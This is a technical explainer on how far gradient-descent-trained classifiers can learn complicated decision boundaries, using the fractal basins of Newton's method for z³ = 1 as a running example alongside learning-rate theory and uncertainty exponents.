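# Complex decision boundaries: what gradient descent can learn and how reliable classifiers are near their edges

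## Decision boundaries, basins of attraction and three senses of "learnable"

A classifier is a rule that gives every possible input one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter has two labels, and a program that reads handwritten digits has ten. The rule divides the inputs into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a large number of adjustable weights. Their developers set the weights by gradient descent, a long series of small changes, each in the direction that most reduces a measure of error. Researchers study which boundaries this training can produce when the correct one is complicated, and how far people can trust a classifier's answers for inputs close to a boundary.

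The correct boundary can be extremely complicated even when the rule that defines it fits on one line. A standard example comes from a method for solving equations.

### Newton's method as a classification problem

The equation z³ = 1 has one real solution, z = 1, and two more among the complex numbers. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and can be drawn as a point in a plane, a units across and b units up. The other two solutions are −0.5 + 0.866i and −0.5 − 0.866i, to three decimals. The three solutions form an equilateral triangle centered on 0.

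Newton's method finds such solutions, or roots, by repeated correction. It takes a guess z, replaces the equation by its straight-line approximation at z, and solves that easier equation to get the next guess. For z³ = 1 the correction comes to

z → z − (z³ − 1)/(3z²).

Close to a root, this roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step. Farther away, the outcome is harder to predict. In *My substack icon*, b3en tried the starting point −0.5 + 0.2i. The table shows what happens from there and from a second point a tenth of a unit above it.

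| Step | From −0.5 + 0.2i | From −0.5 + 0.3i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 + 0.926i | 0.128 + 1.065i |
| 2 | 0.167 + 0.366i | −0.196 + 0.641i |
| 3 | −1.239 − 1.314i | −0.745 + 0.842i |
| 4 | −0.832 − 0.978i | −0.529 + 0.823i |
| 5 | −0.587 − 0.852i | −0.497 + 0.865i |
| End | −0.5 − 0.866i | −0.5 + 0.866i |

The upper left root is the nearest to both starts, but only the second reaches it. A third start, −0.5 + 0.1i, goes to 1, the root farthest from it. The three starts lie on a line segment one fifth of a unit long but have three different destinations.

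Labelling every point of the plane by the root it reaches is a classification problem with a pair of numbers as input and three possible labels. Epureanu and Greenside coloured a grid of a million starts this way in *Fractal Basins of Attraction Associated with a Damped Newton's Method*. Their picture has large areas of solid colour around the roots, with braided chains of smaller and smaller patches in all three colours between them. The edges would be straight lines if each start went to its nearest root, which they remark one would naively expect.

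With only two roots, each start goes to the nearer root, as one would naively expect, and the edge is the straight line midway between them. Arthur Cayley worked this out in the nineteenth century, as *Solving Cubic Equations By the Quadratic Formula* (2014) recounts, but he got stuck on the cubic. *Dynamics of Newton maps* (2018) quotes his 1879 remark that the cubic case "appears to present considerable difficulty".

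The braiding has a cause that one can trace by hand. Newton's correction for z³ = 1 is the same as

z → 2z/3 + 1/(3z²),

and the second term grows without limit as z approaches 0. The formula therefore sends a tiny disc around 0 to everything outside some huge circle. All three colours extend that far out, so the tiny disc must contain all three colours too, however small it is. The same then holds around any point that lands on 0. One of these is about −0.794, and blbadger, in *Roots of polynomial equations part I*, finds another at about −1.434, which lands on −0.794 and then on 0. Every point has three predecessors of this kind (counting complex ones), so there are 3 points that reach 0 in one step, 9 that reach it in two, 27 in three, and so on without end. Each of them has all three colours packed around it.

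*The Newton-Raphson fractal*, which uses the mirror-image equation z³ = −1, points out that no two colours share a stretch of border, because the third always lies between them. Every point on the edge touches all three regions, which mathematicians call the Wada property. Starts exactly on the edge never reach a root. Some of them cycle forever around a closed loop, and the paper counts 6 points that alternate in pairs, 24 that cycle in threes and 72 that cycle in fours. The edge has zero area, so a start picked at random has a label with probability 1, and the only difficulty is knowing which label.

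### Attractors, basins and box dimension

In a dynamical system, a process that applies one rule repeatedly, an attractor is a state or set of states that the process settles into whenever it starts close enough. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. Each root of z³ = 1 is an attractor, and each coloured region is the basin of one root. An attractor can also be a loop. For the equation z³ − 2z + 2 = 0, Newton's method sends 0 to 1 and 1 back to 0. A whole region of starting points falls into this loop and never reaches a root, so a classifier for this equation would need a fourth label in addition to the three for the roots.

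Predicting which basin a starting point belongs to is a classification problem. In *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict where a physical system ends up. The attractors are the labels, and the network's decision regions represent the basins. Basins make good test cases for classifiers because a computer can find the correct label of almost any input by running the process, as precisely as its computing resources allow.

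A fractal is a set with structure at every scale: magnify any part of it and more detail appears. The usual way to put a number on this is the box dimension. Cover the set with boxes of side ε, count the boxes needed, N(ε), and then shrink the boxes. If the count grows like

N(ε) ∝ ε^(−D),

then D is the box dimension. For a straight line, boxes a third of the size mean 3 times as many boxes, so D = 1. For a filled square they mean 9 times as many, and D = 2. The Koch curve lies in between. To draw it, take a line segment, replace its middle third by the other two sides of an equilateral triangle, and repeat this on every new segment for ever. The finished curve consists of 4 copies of itself, each a third of the size, so boxes a third of the size mean 4 times as many, and D = log 4/log 3 ≈ 1.26.

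Epureanu and Greenside estimated that the edge between the three basins of z³ = 1 has a dimension of about 1.42, using a close relative of the box dimension that gives more weight to parts of the set where points fall more densely. At that dimension, covering the edge with boxes a third of the size takes almost 4.8 times as many boxes. Wagemakers, Srivastava and Sanjuán (2026), in *Basin Adjacency Graphs*, found nearly the same value in two other ways. They first counted the separate patches of colour on finer and finer grids, and the number grew as the 1.424th power of the resolution. This exponent need not match the dimension of an edge in general, because a fractal edge can separate two unbroken regions. It does match closely here, since their second calculation, from the uncertainty exponent (a measure of how often a small error in the starting point changes the destination), gave a dimension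 of 1.429.

The boundary between basins depends on the method used to find the roots as well as on the roots themselves. Epureanu and Greenside also tried a damped version of Newton's method, which shortens each step until the error falls by a set proportion. The roots are the same and the unbroken areas of each basin are larger, but the boundary is still fractal, with a dimension of about 1.29.

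Most classifiers take far more than two numbers as input. With n inputs, a smooth boundary has dimension n − 1, and a fractal boundary usually has a dimension between n − 1 and n.

### How a network draws an edge

A neural network with weights θ gives an input x a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. A decision region is the set of all inputs that get the same label. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs x for which, for every distance ε > 0, some change to x of less than ε switches the label. This definition applies to both straight lines and Newton's braids.

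"Decision boundary" can also mean either the true boundary, which separates inputs by their correct labels, or the learned boundary, which separates them by the labels the trained network assigns. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest decision boundary. Some papers use "margin" for the gap between the two highest scores, which is easier to compute but is not a distance. The points −0.5 + 0.2i and −0.5 + 0.3i have different true labels, so the true boundary crosses the segment between them, and at least one of them has a true margin of 0.05 or less.

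Training needs a set of examples with known labels and a measure of error. Gradient descent can't use the number of mistakes as that measure, because the number changes only when the decision boundary passes over an example. Everywhere else, a small change in the weights leaves it the same, so there is no slope to follow. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, most often the cross-entropy. To compute it, they convert the network's scores into probabilities and give each example a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9, 0.7 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.01. The error measure is the average loss over all the examples.

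Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the step

θ → θ − η g(θ),

where g(θ) is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice the computer usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time. Each step shifts the scores slightly and with them the places where the two highest scores tie, which is where the learned boundary runs. No step of the procedure refers to the true boundary. All the information about it comes from the labels of the examples.

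### Three questions in one word

"Can a network learn this boundary?" can mean at least three things, and much disagreement comes from confusing them. Theorists separate them by splitting a trained network's error into parts. *Strong overall error analysis for the training of artificial neural networks* (2020) divides it into approximation, generalisation and optimisation errors, and the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same division.

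The approximation error concerns what a network can express. A boundary is expressible if some setting of the weights computes the labelling, even if no one can find that setting. Classical theorems show that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but they don't give the required size. A labelling isn't continuous, because it jumps at the boundary, so the theorems guarantee agreement only outside a thin strip along the boundary. For Newton's basins, this is the best one can hope for. A finite network of common ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, draws boundaries from finitely many flat pieces, and these can't form a fractal. The network can follow the braids only down to some scale. How fast the required size grows with the detail, and how much adding layers helps,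 are separate questions.

The generalisation or statistical error comes from having only a finite sample. Suppose someone labels 1,000 random starts in the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. There is then on average one start per 0.004 units of area, a patch about 0.06 across. Braids much finer than that mostly fall between the examples, and countless labellings fit the sample equally well but differ in the gaps. Halving the spacing takes 4 times as many examples in the plane, and about 1,000 times as many if the inputs have ten numbers instead of two. There is also a trade-off between this error and the approximation error. In the bounds given in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), adding weights lowers the approximation error but raises the generalisation term.

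The remaining error is the optimisation error. Even if suitable weights exist and the sample is large enough to single them out, gradient descent still has to reach them from a random start by following the local slope, which may be nearly flat or may lead somewhere else. A labelling is learnable by gradient descent, in the strict sense, if training from an ordinary random start reaches low error in a practical number of steps. This is the least understood part. *Strong overall error analysis* describes working out how fast the optimisation error shrinks with the number of steps as one of the most challenging problems in the field, and sets it aside.

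The three failures look the same in a network's output. If a network assigns −0.5 + 0.2i to the wrong root, it may have too few weights to represent the small region around that point, the training set may have no examples in that region, or training may have stopped at weights that don't capture it. A larger network fixes only the first problem, and more data fixes only the second.

All three errors are averages over the inputs. Inputs very close to the boundary are usually a small share of the total, so a network can get nearly all of them wrong and still have a low average error.

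### Two spaces, two kinds of basin

Basins of attraction also occur in parameter space, and these are easy to confuse with basins in the input space. The input space contains the things to be classified, which for Newton's method are the points of the plane. The parameter space contains every possible setting of the network's weights. A small network with 2 inputs, 100 hidden units and 3 outputs has 603 weights, so its parameter space has 603 dimensions. Each point in that space corresponds to a complete colouring of the plane, and training traces a path through parameter space.

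Gradient descent repeatedly applies one rule, so it has basins too, which are sets of initial weights from which training ends at the same solution. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein compares it to Newton's method, another optimisation procedure that repeats a fixed function. His experiments concern a third space, the space of training settings such as the learning rate, where he found a fractal boundary between the settings for which training succeeds and those for which it diverges.

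None of this determines the shape of the decision boundary in input space. A network could learn a straight boundary through a training process with very intricate basins, and it could also reach much the same blurred version of Newton's braids from almost every random start. Newton's method is a confusing example because a point in its plane can be either a candidate solution or an input. It is a candidate solution when someone uses the method to solve an equation, as a setting of the weights is in training, and an input when a network is trained to predict the outcome.

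### Four views

One view is that the categories people care about have simple boundaries, and that ordinary training finds them. A second is that true boundaries can be fractal, so even a tiny error in an input near the boundary leaves its label uncertain. A third is that gradient descent fails to learn labels that depend on fine detail, even when some setting of the weights would get them right. A fourth is that training misplaces even simple boundaries, so a classifier with an excellent test score can still be wrong about inputs very close to its training examples.

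## The view that categories have simple edges and training finds them

The optimistic view starts with the things people classify, then turns to networks. In a 2008 essay, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures each object as a point in a space with one dimension for every property an object can have, such as its mass, its volume and each letter of its DNA. Robins lie close together, sparrows and pigeons form clusters nearby, and penguins and ostriches lie farther out. Together, these birds form a larger group. On this account, the word "bird" points to that group, which existed before anyone named it. A definition only has to help the listener find the group, so "feathered flying things" works even though penguins don't fly.

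### The gaps between clusters

For a classifier, the gaps between clusters of data matter most. If almost no inputs fall between two clusters, a boundary can run anywhere through the gap and still label almost everything correctly. García and Petersen (2025) make the same point mathematically in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, noting that many boundaries are valid when the region between two classes holds no data.

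Yudkowsky's image of galaxies implies the gaps, but he doesn't argue for them. He also concedes that a category can be "blurry and bumpy", with an exception to every simple rule. One of his examples is "mother", since egg donors, surrogate mothers and adoptive mothers are all some way from the central case.

Yudkowsky places birds by how similar they seem to people, but an image classifier receives pixel values. Moving a photograph of a robin slightly to the left can change thousands of those values, even though a person sees the same robin. Things that cluster by perceived similarity may therefore be scattered in pixel space.

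Whether a classifier's inputs have gaps between them is therefore an empirical question. García and Petersen looked at three standard collections of small images. They projected MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) onto two dimensions, and some of the classes still lay clearly apart. Such a projection can only bring points closer together, so any gap it shows must also exist among the full images. For CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they saw no gap in two dimensions. The probabilities from a fitted classifier suggested a smaller gap, but this is weaker evidence because fitting a classifier tends to push its probabilities apart.

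García and Petersen measure how empty the neighbourhood of an edge is by a margin exponent, γ. Let P(ε) be the share of inputs that lie within a distance ε of the true boundary. The margin condition is

P(ε) ≤ Cε^γ

for some constant C and every ε > 0. If inputs are spread evenly around a smooth edge, halving the distance halves the share, so γ = 1. With γ = 5, halving the distance cuts the bound 32-fold. If the gap is completely empty, γ can be as large as one likes.

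### How much data a smooth edge takes

Now suppose there is no gap, and we know only that the edge is smooth. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth discrimination analysis*, worked out how fast the error can fall as the number of examples n grows. They describe the edge as a landscape. The first d − 1 of an input's d numbers give a position on the ground, and the last gives a height. Points below the surface have one label, and points above it have the other.

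The smoothness s says roughly how many derivatives the surface has. With s = 1 its slope has a limit, with s = 2 its curvature has one too, and with s below 1 the surface can be jagged everywhere. If all the labels are correct, the best possible method has an error of order

n^(−s/(s+d−1)).

This formula follows, up to logarithmic factors, from a general theorem for labels without noise that Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021) proved in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*.

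The exponent can be derived by constructing edges that no method can tell apart. If we divide the ground into square cells of side h, the surface may or may not have a small bump in each one. Smoothness limits a bump's height to about h^s, so its volume is about h^s × h^(d−1). If the n examples are spread evenly, each bump contains about n × h^(s+d−1) of them. Once this number falls below 1, when h is about n^(−1/(s+d−1)), most bumps contain no example, and any method can only guess whether they are there. At that size, the bumps have a total volume of about h^s, which is the formula above. Mammen and Tsybakov's proof that no method can do better uses bumps of this kind.

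For s = 2 and two inputs, the exponent is 2/3, so cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(3/2), or about 32, times as much data. With ten inputs the exponent is 2/11, and the same improvement takes 10^(11/2), or about 316,000, times as much. This growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and for 784 inputs the factor has 393 digits, so smoothness alone can't explain why networks can classify handwritten digits.

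Real labels are also sometimes ambiguous. Mammen and Tsybakov handle this with a low-noise condition, which many later papers call a margin condition too, although it concerns labels instead of distances. It limits the share of inputs for which the two classes are almost equally likely: the share where their densities differ by less than t may be at most a constant times t^κ. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary*, state the resulting best rate for the avoidable part of the error as

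n^(−s(κ+1)/(s(κ+2)+(d−1)κ)).

As κ grows, this approaches the formula for perfect labels. κ is 1 in the ordinary case where the two densities cross at a steady slope. With κ = 1, two inputs and s = 2, the exponent is 4/7, so a tenfold cut takes 56 times as much data, compared with 32 times for perfect labels.

Gaps make the problem easier still. For an edge with s = 1 and a margin exponent γ, García and Petersen give the best rate as n^(−γ/(γ+d−1)), apart from logarithmic factors. With ten inputs and γ = 1, a tenfold cut in error takes ten billion times the data. With γ = 9 it takes 100 times, and with γ = 81 about 13 times. Gaps can make up for many inputs, but in this formula γ has to grow with the number of inputs.

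Error can fall even faster than 1/n. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, refuted a conjecture that 1/n was the limit, and Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, extended such faster rates to deep networks. They assume that no input is close to a toss-up between the labels, and that the probability of a label varies smoothly from input to input. A smooth function can only get from "probably a cat" to "probably a dog" by passing through "could be either", so together these assumptions imply a gap in the data. The remaining errors then disappear once the fitted function is close enough to the true probabilities to be on the right side of one half everywhere, even if it doesn't match them exactly.

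### How networks reach these rates

A network of ReLU units can follow a smooth surface closely. To stay within ε of a surface with smoothness s over d − 1 inputs, it needs about ε^(−(d−1)/s) nonzero weights. A few more units compare the surface with the last coordinate and turn the result into a label. The approximation error is then about ε, and the generalisation error is roughly the number of weights divided by n. The best compromise makes the two equal:

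ε = ε^(−(d−1)/s)/n.

Solving for ε gives n^(−s/(s+d−1)) again. Meyer (2022), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting*, proved that networks reach the best rate up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier results for networks had fallen short of this. Hu and colleagues reached this rate by fitting a separate network to each region and combining the networks.

Meyer also shows that the curse of dimensionality can be avoided if the height of the surface is a sum of curves that each depend on a single input. The rate then depends on the hardest of these curves, not on the number of inputs. For s = 2 the exponent is 2/3, the same as in the plane, even with a thousand inputs.

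Another way around it goes back to the statistician Andrew Barron. Write the height of the surface as a combination of waves, and let F(ξ) be the strength of the wave with frequency ξ. The surface belongs to the Barron class if

∫ |ξ| |F(ξ)| dξ ≤ C

for some constant C. Fast waves may occur, but they have to be weak. A surface like this is an average over a large population of simple units, each of which varies in only one direction. A random sample of N units from that population comes close to the average for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. The error is at most C√(d/N), so the number of inputs appears under a square root instead of in an exponent.

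Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers*, used this to show that networks with three hidden layers can learn Barron edges with an error of about n^(−1/4) if the inputs are spread evenly. Petersen and Voigtlaender then showed that the best possible exponent is about 1/3 when the inputs have many dimensions, and that networks can nearly reach it. García and Petersen (2024), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, showed that a margin helps here too, proving a rate of about n^(−γ/(γ+2)), whose exponent doesn't depend on d.

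| Assumption about the edge | Inputs | Error falls like | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness 2 | 2 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| Smoothness 2 | 10 | n^(−2/11) | 316,000 times |
| Smoothness 2, sum of one-input curves | 10 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| Barron class | Many | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Barron class, margin exponent 5 | Many | n^(−5/7) | 25 times |

These rates omit constants, including C. An edge can be in the Barron class with a C so large that the guarantee is useless for any realistic amount of data. The Barron condition also has to apply to the edge itself. Petersen and Voigtlaender considered the more obvious alternative, in which a Barron function gives each input a score and the sign of the score decides the label, but this does not restrict the edge. For any finite set of points with any labels, some smooth function has the right signs, and dividing it by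 a large number makes C as small as one likes without changing any sign. A smooth score function with a small C can therefore have a very irregular edge.

### What the theorems leave to gradient descent

The theorems behind the table assume that someone has found the best-fitting network, and don't show that gradient descent finds it. In the terms of the previous section, they bound the approximation and generalisation errors and assume that the optimisation error is zero. Meyer acknowledges that the method in the theorem requires the global minimum of a highly non-convex function of the weights, which is usually infeasible to compute. Hu and colleagues add that minimising the number of mistakes directly is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an efficient method that always works.

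Some proofs do cover gradient descent. The most recent, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026), shows that deep networks trained this way reach the best possible rates.

The result applies to regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a label, and to networks so wide that training barely changes any single weight. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, a much simpler model with fixed features. Tepakbong and colleagues mention similar proofs for classification with a hard margin, but object that this regime doesn't capture what deeper networks can express.

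Experimental evidence also comes from a 2024 paper by García and Petersen, who trained networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on problems with 3, 50 and 784 inputs. The true edge was part of a sphere in the first two problems, and the third was to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They thinned out the examples near the edge to produce ten margin exponents between 0.1 and 5, and averaged over at least 57 repetitions. With the widest margins, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. On the sphere problems, about 250 times as much data cut the loss by a factor of slightly more than 100. With thin margins, the same increase cut it only about tenfold, which is closer to n^(−1/2).

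Ordinary training can therefore come close to the theoretical rates, at least on easy problems. A sphere is about as simple as a curved edge can be. For the digits, García and Petersen could not directly measure distances to the true edge, so they used an earlier network's confidence instead. They kept only images that this network had labelled correctly, and removed the 0.1% nearest to its edge. This selection made it likely that the task would be easy for another network.

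### Coarse patterns first

Many edges fit the same examples, so it matters which one training finds. Networks tend to learn simple functions rather than complex ones that fit equally well, a tendency known as simplicity bias. One form of it is spectral bias, in which networks fit slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones.

A network with one input and one hidden layer of many ReLU units shows how this can happen. Its output is a chain of straight segments with a bend at each unit. Suppose the bends stay at fixed, evenly spaced positions and gradient descent adjusts only how sharp they are. At the same height, sin(kx) curves k² times as strongly as sin(x), so it needs bends k² times as sharp. The same amount of adjustment therefore produces a wave only 1/k² as high. The gradient for sin(kx) is also weaker by a factor of k², so each step removes a share of the remaining error only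 1/k⁴ as large as it would for sin(x), ignoring effects at the ends of the interval.

Suppose a network is trained to fit sin(x) + sin(3x), and each step halves its error in the slow wave, sin(x). After 7 steps it has learned more than 99% of the slow wave but only about 4% of the fast one, sin(3x). It takes 744 steps to learn 99% of the fast wave, even though weights that fit both waves exist from the start. Engineers can weaken this bias toward slow waves by giving the network high-frequency waves of the input as extra inputs, known as Fourier features.

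In classification, learning the low-frequency waves first is often enough. A label jumps at the edge, and a sharp jump contains waves of every frequency, but the classifier only needs its scores to cross the threshold in the right place. A blurred step crosses its halfway point where the sharp step jumps, so a network can get a broad edge right long before its scores become sharp. However, the blur averages away any stripe narrower than itself.

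*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reviews evidence that transformers, the networks behind most language models, typically learn patterns that involve a few inputs before those that involve many. It also reports that larger networks often favor simple functions even though they can represent more complex ones.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain the bias as a form of data compression. The best rule is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that correct the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a classifier has to tell ships from trucks. The rule "blue background means ship" might take 100 bits to describe and be right 90% of the time, while a rule about the shapes of ships and trucks takes 5,000 bits and is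 always right. Correcting the background rule takes about 0.47 bits per example, so it needs fewer bits in total up to about 10,400 examples, after which the shape rule needs fewer. On a partly synthetic benchmark, they found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

The example also shows when the bias causes errors. A network trained on 5,000 of these photographs would do well on similar ones but fail on a truck parked by the sea. More data of the same kind would eventually fix this, unless every ship in the collection had a blue background and no truck did.

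Other recent work finds that the bias helps more on some tasks than on others. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures the bias by frequency and distinguishes its role across types of image task. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites earlier work in which the bias of ReLU networks was nearly ideal for classifying images but not adequate for tabular data. The same paper notes that classical learning theory proves a method generalises well if it chooses from a simple class of models, but that no one has proved a comparable theorem for modern networks, where explanations rely on the simplicity of the one model that training produces.

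### Which steps need a smooth edge

The argument from clusters doesn't need a smooth edge. If the gap between the classes is empty, the classifier can use any surface that passes through the gap, whatever the shape of the true edge. Caragea and colleagues cite a result that Barron functions can separate two classes exactly when the classes lie some positive distance apart. But a function that goes from −1 to 1 across a gap of width δ has a slope of at least 2/δ somewhere, and C must be at least as large as that slope, so the guarantee weakens as the gap narrows.

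Newton's basins have no gaps between them because the starting points fill the plane. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that it is about empirical clusters and largely leaves mathematics aside, and the basins are a good example of why. With evenly spread starts and an edge of dimension 1.43, the margin exponent is about 2 − 1.43 = 0.57, so reducing the distance from the edge 100-fold reduces the share of starts within that distance only about 14-fold, compared with 100-fold for a smooth edge.

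The amount of data needed rises gradually as the surface gets less smooth. The formula n^(−s/(s+d−1)) still holds for a jagged surface with s below 1. In the plane, a surface with s = 0.57 can have a dimension as high as 1.43, the same as Newton's edge. Cutting the error tenfold then takes about 570 times the data, compared with 32 times for s = 2, which is far more but not prohibitive. It is harder to say how much data Newton's edge would need, because its scattered patches don't form the surface of a single landscape. It is also unclear how much a margin helps with jagged edges, because for small s there is a large gap between the rates that García and Petersen can rule out and the best rate anyone has achieved.

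The Barron results require regularity. Every Barron surface has a limit on its slope, so it has the same dimension as a flat surface and can't be fractal. The main way to avoid the curse of dimensionality therefore doesn't work for fractal edges.

Spectral bias depends most directly on smoothness. It helps when the coarse pattern gives the right labels and the fine detail is noise, but when the labels depend on the fine detail, it slows training or leads it to the wrong edge.

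## The view that true edges can be fractal

Two groups can form obvious clusters and still have a very messy edge between them. A writer known as faul_sname made this point in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. faul_sname used to picture clusters as widely spaced clouds of points, and assumed that clean lines would still separate them if a larger sample brought them close together. faul_sname's counterexample is a picture of the plane in which each point is coloured by which of the three roots of z³ = 1 Newton's method reaches from there (the method is misnamed "Euler Method" in the comment). Each root has a solid area of its own colour around it, much like a cluster, but the edge between these areas is fractal.

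One example is enough to show that clusters need not have clean edges, but it doesn't show how much a fractal edge harms prediction or how often such edges occur. faul_sname's real-world example is Sohl-Dickstein's fractal boundary between training settings that work and those that fail. Liang and Montúfar (2025) have since proved, in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, that the boundary between starting weights that lead training to converge and those that lead it to diverge can also be fractal. Both results are about whether training works, not about the categories a network has to learn.

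### Final-state sensitivity

Physicists have the same problem when they predict where a system will end up, because they can't measure its starting point exactly. If the measurement may be off by up to ε, the prediction is safe only when the measured start is farther than ε from every basin boundary. Otherwise, the true start may be on the other side of a boundary. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that reliable predictions for systems with several attractors commonly require very accurate starting points. They related this problem, known as final-state sensitivity, to the fractal dimension of the boundary.

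The relation comes from counting boxes. Covering a boundary of box dimension d takes about ε^(−d) boxes of side ε, and in a space of D dimensions each box has a volume of ε^D. Together the boxes fill a volume of about ε^(D−d), so the share of uncertain starts is

f(ε) ∝ ε^α, where α = D − d.

This α is the uncertainty exponent. A smooth boundary has d = D − 1 and α = 1, so improving precision tenfold cuts the number of uncertain starting points tenfold. A fractal boundary usually has an α between 0 and 1, so the same improvement reduces that number by less.

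Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, describe how to measure α. Their method runs the process from a random starting point and from two points a distance ε to either side of it. The starting point counts as uncertain if the three runs don't all end at the same attractor. Repeating this for many starting points and many values of ε gives α as the slope of log f against log ε, where f is the fraction of starting points that are uncertain at each ε.

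This test can miss some of the boundary, because a nudge may cross the boundary twice and land back in the same basin. The test can then give a lower dimension than the box dimension. Pelikan (1985), in *A dynamical meaning of fractal dimension*, proved that the two dimensions agree for some classes of systems, and researchers conjecture that they agree for typical systems. *Scaling Properties of Saddle-Node Bifurcations on Fractal Basin Boundaries* cites another proof for one- and two-dimensional systems that are uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that they stretch or shrink distances at no less than a fixed rate everywhere on the boundary.

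Some physical models have very small exponents. *Interaction of free-floating planets with a star-planet pair* (2012) studies a stray planet meeting a star that already has a planet, and reports an α of about 0.257 in one region of starting conditions. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports that in a model of connected nerve cells, reducing uncertainty tenfold requires 10^5.6 times better precision, which corresponds to an α of about 0.18.

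| Boundary | α | Extra precision for a tenfold cut in uncertain starts |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 10 times |
| Koch curve | 0.74 | 23 times |
| Newton's basins for z³ = 1 | 0.57 | 56 times |
| Planet encounter | 0.26 | 7,800 times |
| Coupled neurons | 0.18 | 400,000 times |

Fractal boundaries arise easily in processes that stretch and fold. Aguirre and colleagues illustrate this with a rectangle of starting points. One step of the process stretches the rectangle, folds it into an S and lays it back across its old position. Parts that stick out on the left go to one attractor, and parts that stick out on the right go to another. This divides the original rectangle into seven vertical stripes, of which two go left, two go right, and the three between them stay inside. The next step splits each of these three into seven thinner stripes, and so on forever.

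If the seven stripes are equally wide, (3/7)^k of the starts are still undecided after k steps, and they lie in stripes of width 7^(−k). An error of ε = 7^(−k) therefore leaves about (3/7)^k of the starts uncertain. That share equals ε^0.44, so the boundary has a dimension of about 1.56.

Many systems stretch and fold in this way. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal basin boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. Aguirre and colleagues list examples from oscillators, electrical circuits, predator-prey models and the escape of stars from galaxies. *The Basins Zoo* (2025) catalogues systems from many sciences by type of boundary. Epureanu and Greenside add that fractal basins are typical of Newton's method in general.

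### What a fractal edge costs a learner

The uncertainty exponent also gives a rough learning curve. Suppose someone labels n random inputs correctly, spread evenly over a space of D dimensions. A nearest-neighbour classifier then gives each new input the label of the closest example. The examples lie about n^(−1/D) apart. The classifier can only get an input wrong if the boundary passes between that input and its nearest example, so the input must be within about n^(−1/D) of the boundary. With this distance as ε, the formula for uncertain starts becomes

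error ∝ n^(−α/D).

For an ordinary curve in the plane, the error falls as n^(−1/2), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. For a Koch curve, α is about 0.74 and the error falls as n^(−0.37), so the same reduction takes about 510 times as much data. For Newton's basins, it takes about 3,200 times as much. These figures are for a method that does not use the edge's smoothness. In the plane, the best method for an edge of smoothness 2 needs only 32 times as much data for the same reduction.

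Roughness has much the same effect as extra inputs. With D inputs, this classifier's error on a smooth edge is n^(−1/D), so an edge with exponent α is as hard to learn as a smooth edge with D/α inputs. The Koch curve in the plane is equivalent to a smooth edge with 2.7 inputs, and Newton's edge to one with 3.5. Cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times the data for a smooth edge with three inputs, which is more than the Koch curve takes with two. With ten inputs, it takes 10 billion times the data for a smooth edge and about 35 trillion times for an edge with α = 0.74. Neither amount is feasible, and most of the data requirement comes from the number of inputs.

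Lecué, in *Classification with Minimax Fast Rates for Classes of Bayes Rules*, proved almost the same rate for a similar method. It divides the input space into equal cells and gives each cell the majority label of the examples in it. If each cell contains about log n examples, there are K = n/log n cells. A cell that lies entirely on one side of the boundary almost always gets the right label, so most errors occur in the cells that the boundary crosses. A boundary of dimension d crosses about K^(d/D) of them, which makes the error about

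(log n/n)^((D−d)/D).

Since D − d = α, this matches the nearest-neighbour formula apart from the logarithm. Lecué states the theorem in terms of a limit on how many cells of each size are needed to fill in the labelling, rather than dimension. A boundary of dimension d corresponds to a limit of about 2^(dj) cells after the cell's side is halved j times. The theorem also allows some wrong labels, as long as no input has close to a 50% chance of either label and the inputs are spread fairly evenly.

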